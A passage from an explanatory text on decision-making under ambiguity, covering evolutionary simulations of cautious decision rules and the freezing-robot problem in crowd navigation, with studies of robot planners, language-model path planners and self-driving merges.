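Later work dealt with the choice of p. A program that has seen only a few hands has a poor model of its opponent, especially in situations that rarely occur. In 2009, Johanson and Bowling gave the model more weight in situations where the program had more observations. Ganzfried and Sandholm then showed how a program can exploit an opponent and still guarantee the equilibrium result on average, by risking only what it has gained from the opponent's earlier mistakes. These guarantees are more attractive in poker than in a cooperative game,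 because the most a partnership player can guarantee himself is the 4 he gets by staying out, however good the partnership might be.

### Which attitudes survive

Evolutionary models reward an agent for doing better than other agents, rather than for doing well. Schipper (2021), in *The evolutionary stability of optimism, pessimism, and complete ignorance*, studies which attitudes to ambiguity natural selection would preserve. His players have neo-additive preferences, and some never respond to what others do. He finds, with qualifications, that among these unresponsive players optimism is stable when actions are strategic substitutes and pessimism when they are strategic complements.

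The example of the neighbours with the blocked road shows how optimism could spread. An optimist is sure that his neighbour will clear the road, so he stays at home. A neighbour who knows this clears it, which gives her a payoff of 6 and him 10. With the higher payoff, the optimist would leave more descendants, but two optimists would both stay at home and get nothing.

In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) simulate competition between decision rules in many games. They place 200 agents on a grid of 400 cells, each with its own randomly generated game and belief set. Some agents use maximin, some minimax regret, and some maximise expected payoff under a single belief drawn at random from the set. Others maximise the two players' combined payoff or choose at random. The agents play their neighbours and move around for 50 rounds. The lowest-scoring tenth then die,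 and types that have earned more in total are more likely to replace them.

Over up to 500 generations, expected-payoff agents usually won when each agent faced a problem alone, but minimax regret won when there were only three actions. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the three main rules did about equally well with three actions, and expected payoff did best with seven. In coordination games, where the best reply to any action is the same action, either maximin or minimax regret always took over.

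This might be only because of how the agents get their beliefs. Two maximin agents who meet in a cell have the same belief set, so they choose the same action and coordinate. Two expected-payoff agents draw separate beliefs and may choose differently. Galeazzi and Rich therefore repeated the simulation with slightly different belief sets for each agent, and the results hardly changed. They also tried giving all expected-payoff agents in a cell a single shared belief, but these agents still rarely survived.

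One reason is that expected-payoff agents often coordinated on a worse outcome. Suppose two people want to meet, and both would prefer the bar to the bathroom. If each believes that the other will probably go to the bathroom, they both go there. An agent with a wide belief set doesn't favour either guess and gives more weight to the payoffs, which are higher at the bar. Another reason is that agents using maximin and agents using minimax regret often choose the same action, so they can coordinate with each other.

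### Why evolution can favour retreat

These results seem to contradict the theory that worst-case rules make players abandon good partnerships. The conflict is partly about what counts as success. Galeazzi and Rich discuss the Stag Hunt, in which a player who hunts stags gets 3 if the other player does too and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunts hares always gets 2. If a player's belief set includes every possibility and he has to pick a definite action, he will hunt hares under both maximin and minimax regret. An expected-payoff player hunts stags if he thinks the other player is more than 2/3 likely to do so.

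Suppose the population starts with equal numbers of the three types, and the beliefs of expected-payoff players are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A third of those players hunt stags, or a ninth of the whole population. A stag hunter therefore averages 3 × 1/9 = 0.33. Expected-payoff players as a group average about 1.44, while everyone else gets 2. The expected-payoff players gradually die out, leaving a population that hunts hares for 2 each when everyone could have had 3 by hunting stags.

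The theory predicts this same retreat, which is a failure by the theory's standard because everyone could have done better. Success in the simulation only requires doing better than rivals, as the cautious types did, so their survival doesn't show that caution made anyone better off.

The partnership game can have the opposite outcome. Suppose q could again be anything from 0.3 to 0.9 and players have to pick definite actions. Maximin players stay out, minimax regret players join, and five-sixths of expected-payoff players join if their beliefs are spread evenly over the range. With equal numbers of each type, 61 per cent of the population joins. The average payoffs are

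> maximin: 4
>
> expected payoff: 5/6 × 6.11 + 1/6 × 4 = 5.76
>
> minimax regret: 6.11.

Minimax regret players increase fastest, which makes joining even more attractive, and the share of maximin players falls. Maximin and minimax regret both count as ambiguity-sensitive across the simulations, so a finding that such rules are adaptive doesn't establish whether worst-case caution is adaptive.

The coordination games also differ from the partnership game and Ui's investment project, where theorists found retreat and a maximin player can leave altogether. Payoffs in the coordination games are random, so there is almost never a completely safe action. A maximin player therefore has to depend on the other player and can only choose which action to coordinate on.

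Finally, the agents never learn. The belief set in each game stays the same for all 500 generations, even if the population's behaviour changes completely. Expected-payoff agents keep acting on arbitrary beliefs about neighbours they could have observed. An agent that counted its neighbours' choices would soon stop hunting stags alone. It would also notice if most of them had started to hunt stags, while a maximin agent with a fixed belief set would keep hunting hares.

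## Robots and vehicles that stop among people

An over-cautious robot in a crowd may stop moving altogether, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. Trautman (2013) explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that once a crowd is complex enough, the program that plans the robot's path classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then halts or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

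Halting resembles Bewley's inertia, with standing still as the status quo. But many of these planners assign a single probability to each way people might move, so their uncertainty isn't strictly Knightian. They behave like worst-case rules because they discard any path whose chance of collision exceeds a fixed limit, however much the robot would gain by taking it. If no path remains, the robot stops.

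### How the free space disappears

Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide is driving down a corridor 4 metres wide. Two people are walking towards it, one centred 1 metre from the left wall and the other 1 metre from the right wall. Each is 0.5 metres wide, which leaves 1.5 metres of clear floor between them.

The planner predicts each person's position separately. It expects both people to keep walking straight, but it allows for a sideways drift of up to 0.4 metres for every second it looks ahead. After t seconds, the clear space between the two regions they might occupy is

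> 1.5 − 2 × 0.4t = 1.5 − 0.8t metres.

This gap is too narrow for the robot after about 1.1 seconds. If the robot will meet the two people in 3 seconds, the regions overlap and cover the corridor from wall to wall. The planner then finds no safe path, even though the people would leave more than twice the width the robot needs if they kept walking straight.

Trautman describes the same growth in uncertainty in predictions from a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method. Each predicted step adds to the uncertainty, and only a new measurement reduces it. Some engineers therefore built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Du Toit and Burdick instead kept the predicted regions small, because the robot would take new measurements and replan as it approached. Either method would let the robot drive between the two people in the corridor.

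### Why sharper predictions are not enough

Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in 2010 that such methods work only when the crowd is sparse enough. Trautman's thesis makes the argument by supposing that the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk. Let c be the cost of a path, including its length and a penalty for collisions. With n people, the planner can achieve at best

> the minimum, over all robot paths, of c(robot path, path of person 1, …, path of person n).

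Each additional person takes up more of the floor, so this minimum rises as the space fills. A planner that doesn't know people's paths can't do better on average than one that does. So in a dense enough crowd, the robot will freeze however well the planner predicts each person's path.

For example, suppose four people walk abreast down the corridor, with 0.5 metres between neighbours. The robot needs 0.6 metres, so even if it perfectly predicts four straight paths, it can't get through. But if the two people in the middle each step 0.2 metres aside, the gap between them widens to 0.9 metres. People often make room for each other like this, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for it.

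The simplest way to include this response is to predict what people will do given the robot's path. Trautman rejects this because the planner could then choose almost any path and expect everyone to clear it, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together. The planner multiplies the probabilities of the individual paths, and then multiplies the result by the following factor for every pair at every moment:

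> 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²).

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. A prediction in which the robot drives into people who keep walking straight therefore gets a very low score. A prediction in which two people step slightly aside scores much higher, because small sidesteps are fairly likely.

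The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination and recalculates as people move. If someone doesn't make room, the new observations eventually outweigh the expectation that they will, and the robot goes around them.

### A robot in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this method at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology, which usually had between 5 and 30 people in it. The robot had to travel 6 metres through a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Diners hardly noticed the robot at first, so the researchers gave it a frame the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and the planners considered the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

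Trautman stayed within a few metres of the robot. If it came within a metre of a person or a wall and a collision seemed imminent, he stopped it and counted the run as unsafe. The trial took about three months and produced 488 runs.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative: predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, with one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
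| Cooperative, with several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |
| Reactive: drives straight and adjusts its speed | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| Human with a remote control | 85 | 0% | 0% |

Because the noncooperative planner had more of its runs in dense crowds, the last column estimates how often each cooperative planner would have been unsafe with the noncooperative planner's mix of densities. After this adjustment, the noncooperative planner was unsafe about twice as often as the better cooperative one, instead of more than three times as often. Trautman's expectations may also have influenced the results, since he decided when to stop the robot.

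The noncooperative planner often tried to avoid the crowd by creeping along the walls, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls. Its caution about people made it less safe overall. Only the reactive planner literally froze. Above an average of 0.55 people per square metre, it made no progress until the crowd thinned out. It looked half a second ahead and chose the highest speed that seemed safe. A reactive planner that could also steer might have got further, so its failure wasn't only due to ignoring cooperation.

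The better cooperative planner took about as long as the human operators at most crowd densities. Trautman and colleagues report that this held up to nearly 1 person per square metre, which they describe as a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. The later journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), lowers the limit to nearly 0.8. The travel times cover only completed runs, and the planner did not match the operators in safety. The human operators never needed an emergency stop, but all five of the planner's runs in the densest crowds were unsafe.

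### Crowd navigation in 2025 and 2026

Many newer planners learn by trial and error in simulations. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, placed a robot with 11 to 21 simulated pedestrians in a square 3 metres wide. They compared their trained planner with ORCA, a geometric method that looks for a velocity at which nobody will collide. In a dense crowd there may be no such velocity, in which case the robot stops. According to *TASC* (2026), ORCA assumes that each agent takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision.

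With 11 pedestrians, ORCA reached the goal without a collision in 95 per cent of runs and the trained planner in 96 per cent. With 21 pedestrians, the figures were 75 and 86 per cent. ORCA's robot also spent more time nearly stationary as the crowd grew, while the trained robot was nearly stationary less than 1 per cent of the time. ORCA did worse even though, unlike the trained planner, it had the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian.

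A robot trained with a heavy penalty for collisions can learn to stand still. Zhang and colleagues also penalised their robot for entering people's personal space, so that it would learn to keep its distance before a collision occurred. They reduced the personal-space penalty when many people were nearby, because otherwise it could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. With 21 pedestrians, the trained planner's success rate was 86 per cent with this reduction and 80 per cent without it.

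However, the trained robot reached its goal in more than 98 per cent of runs, so with 21 pedestrians it arrived after at least one collision in about one run in eight. By this measure, it had overcome freezing but still risked the collisions that freezing prevents.

The results of such tests depend on how the simulated people behave. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses a benchmark in which 20 people avoid one another but don't react to the robot, so a planner can neither succeed by forcing people out of its way nor benefit from the cooperation that Trautman considers essential. A planner that models interaction has also been tried among real people, in the hallways and courtyards of a Munich university campus. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) describes these early trials and calls the results preliminary.

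### Following the crowd or avoiding it

A robot can also reduce its need for cooperation. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to pick a group of pedestrians going in a suitable direction and follow them. The robot froze less than with the methods they compared it with, both among recorded pedestrians and among simulated ones who reacted to it. This works best where people move in streams, as in a busy passage. Trautman found that streams seldom formed in the Caltech cafeteria because diners crossed between food counters in every direction.

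The robot can instead avoid places where people would hold it up. In *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026) plan a robot's route between several stops using predictions of where people will walk. They tested the method on crowd data from a shopping mall and in a simulated museum. It relies less on people's goodwill than joint prediction does, but it can't help a robot whose only destination is in the middle of the crowd.

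### Estimating who is paying attention

Joint prediction is risky when a person hasn't seen the robot or doesn't intend to make room. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025), the robot uses the person's movements to estimate whether this is the case.

Suppose someone is about to cross the robot's path, and the planner starts with a 50 per cent chance that she is "concerned", meaning that she is aware of the danger and willing to help avoid it. It expects a concerned person to slow down and an unconcerned person to keep walking. In one of Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's simulations, the planner gives half of the weight to the expected action and spreads the other half evenly over 25 possible actions, or 2 per cent each. If she keeps walking, the probability that she is unconcerned becomes

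> 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.02) = 96 per cent.

A single step can therefore almost settle whether a pedestrian is concerned, but it can also mislead the planner. If she slows down to read a message, the same calculation gives a 96 per cent chance that she is concerned, although she may not have seen the robot. The robot can also be too cautious if it treats someone who keeps walking as unconcerned. She may have seen it and expect it to stop, and would have stepped aside if it hadn't.

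Amiri and Hosseinzadeh also find that assuming people predict what the robot will do helps. Without this assumption, their planner predicted a wider region where the person might go, and the robot behaved more conservatively. Looking further ahead did not make up for the omission. This supports Trautman's argument in a case with only one person.

### When stopping is the right choice

In the partnership game, a wrong guess about the other player loses 4. A robot's wrong guess can injure someone, so it needs much stronger evidence before it relies on cooperation. Suppose that waiting for a person to pass takes 10 seconds, and that the robot's operator considers a collision as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay. If q is the chance that the person makes room, and a collision is certain if she doesn't, the robot should go ahead only when

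> 10q > 10,000(1 − q), or q > 0.999.

By this calculation, a robot is right to stop even at a 99 per cent chance of cooperation, though stopping may look over-cautious. A slow robot can take more risk. The cafeteria robot had a top speed of 0.3 metres per second and could stop in half a second. If a robot can brake in time after 99 out of 100 wrong guesses, the average loss from a wrong guess falls to 100 seconds, and the robot can go ahead when q is above 0.91.

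In *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot in a simulated factory kept going when its planner could find no route that stayed 1.2 metres away from everyone. It began to pass closer to pedestrians once there was more than about one person per 60 square metres, and with 50 pedestrians it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run.

But stopping isn't always a safe action in the sense used for the partnership game, because its consequences can depend on what people do. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) considers robots in a building during an evacuation. It describes stopping near a crowd as the industry's default and warns that several stopped robots in a narrow corridor can obstruct people trying to leave.

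Trautman and colleagues note that people can't tell whether a stopped robot is switched off or waiting for them. When their cooperative robot had to stop, it turned on the spot to look for a way through. One diner realised what it was doing and kept moving to stay in front of it. If many people learn that a robot always gives way, some may stop making room for it.

### Needless detours around hazards

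Over-caution is easier to measure when the robot has to avoid something that doesn't react to it. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) tested planners on 1,350 problems in a simulated supermarket, restaurant and hospital. The robot received an instruction such as "move carefully" and pictures of what lay along its possible routes, such as a wet floor, a queue or a worker on a ladder. The researchers decided beforehand which route was right, so they could count a detour as needless whenever the right route had none. The table averages the results over the three buildings.

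| Planner | Needless detours | Crossed an area it should never enter |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shortest route | 0% | 72% |
| Avoids every marked area where possible | 67% | 25% |
| Language model writes the route | 17% | 58% |
| Language model picks from three routes | 4% | 37% |
| Language model scores each area separately | 52% | 11% |
| Endo and colleagues' planner, which ranks areas against each other | 38% | 2% |

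Endo and colleagues claim that their planner makes far fewer needless detours than other planners based on language models, but this is true only in comparison with the one that scores each area separately. The other two made fewer needless detours than Endo's planner, though they drove much more often through areas such as the floor around a worker on a ladder. A planner that tried to avoid every marked area did poorly on both measures. When every route crossed a marked area, it couldn't distinguish a minor nuisance from a serious danger.

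Poor descriptions of the pictures caused most of the needless detours by Endo and colleagues' planner. For example, the descriptions often mentioned a cleaning sign but not the dry floor beneath it. When the researchers supplied the accurate descriptions they had used to create the pictures, needless detours fell from 38 to 6 per cent. A more capable language model did not reliably help. Claude Opus 5 avoided one dry floor because it assumed a film of water too thin to see covered it.

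Better information alone therefore removed most of the over-caution about wet floors and similar hazards. It can't do the same in a dense crowd if the planner still treats people's paths as fixed, because whether the robot can get through depends on how people respond to it.

### Merging and crossing on the road

The free space can disappear in the same way for a self-driving car. Suppose the car is planning a 4-second merge into a 30-metre gap between two cars. If the planner allows for the car in front to brake at 2 metres per second squared and the car behind to accelerate at the same rate, each could move 16 metres into the gap. The planner then finds no room, although the driver behind will often ease off to let a car in. Unlike the cafeteria robot, a car at motorway speed can't stop in half a second if that driver doesn't cooperate, so the robot trials don't establish how much cooperation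 a car should assume.

A self-driving car may hesitate or stop because it is over-cautious about other people's intentions, but also because of a sensor fault, a map error, a traffic rule or a delay in receiving instructions from a remote operator. Counting hesitations therefore doesn't show how often over-caution is the cause. To separate these causes, an investigator would need the car's log of what it detected, what it predicted and which paths it rejected.

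The investigator could then run the planner again with the path the other driver actually took. If the car goes ahead in the rerun, uncertainty about that driver probably caused the stop. This wouldn't prove that stopping was a mistake, because the car didn't have that information at the time. The test would also miss cases in which the other driver would have made room only if the car had started to move.
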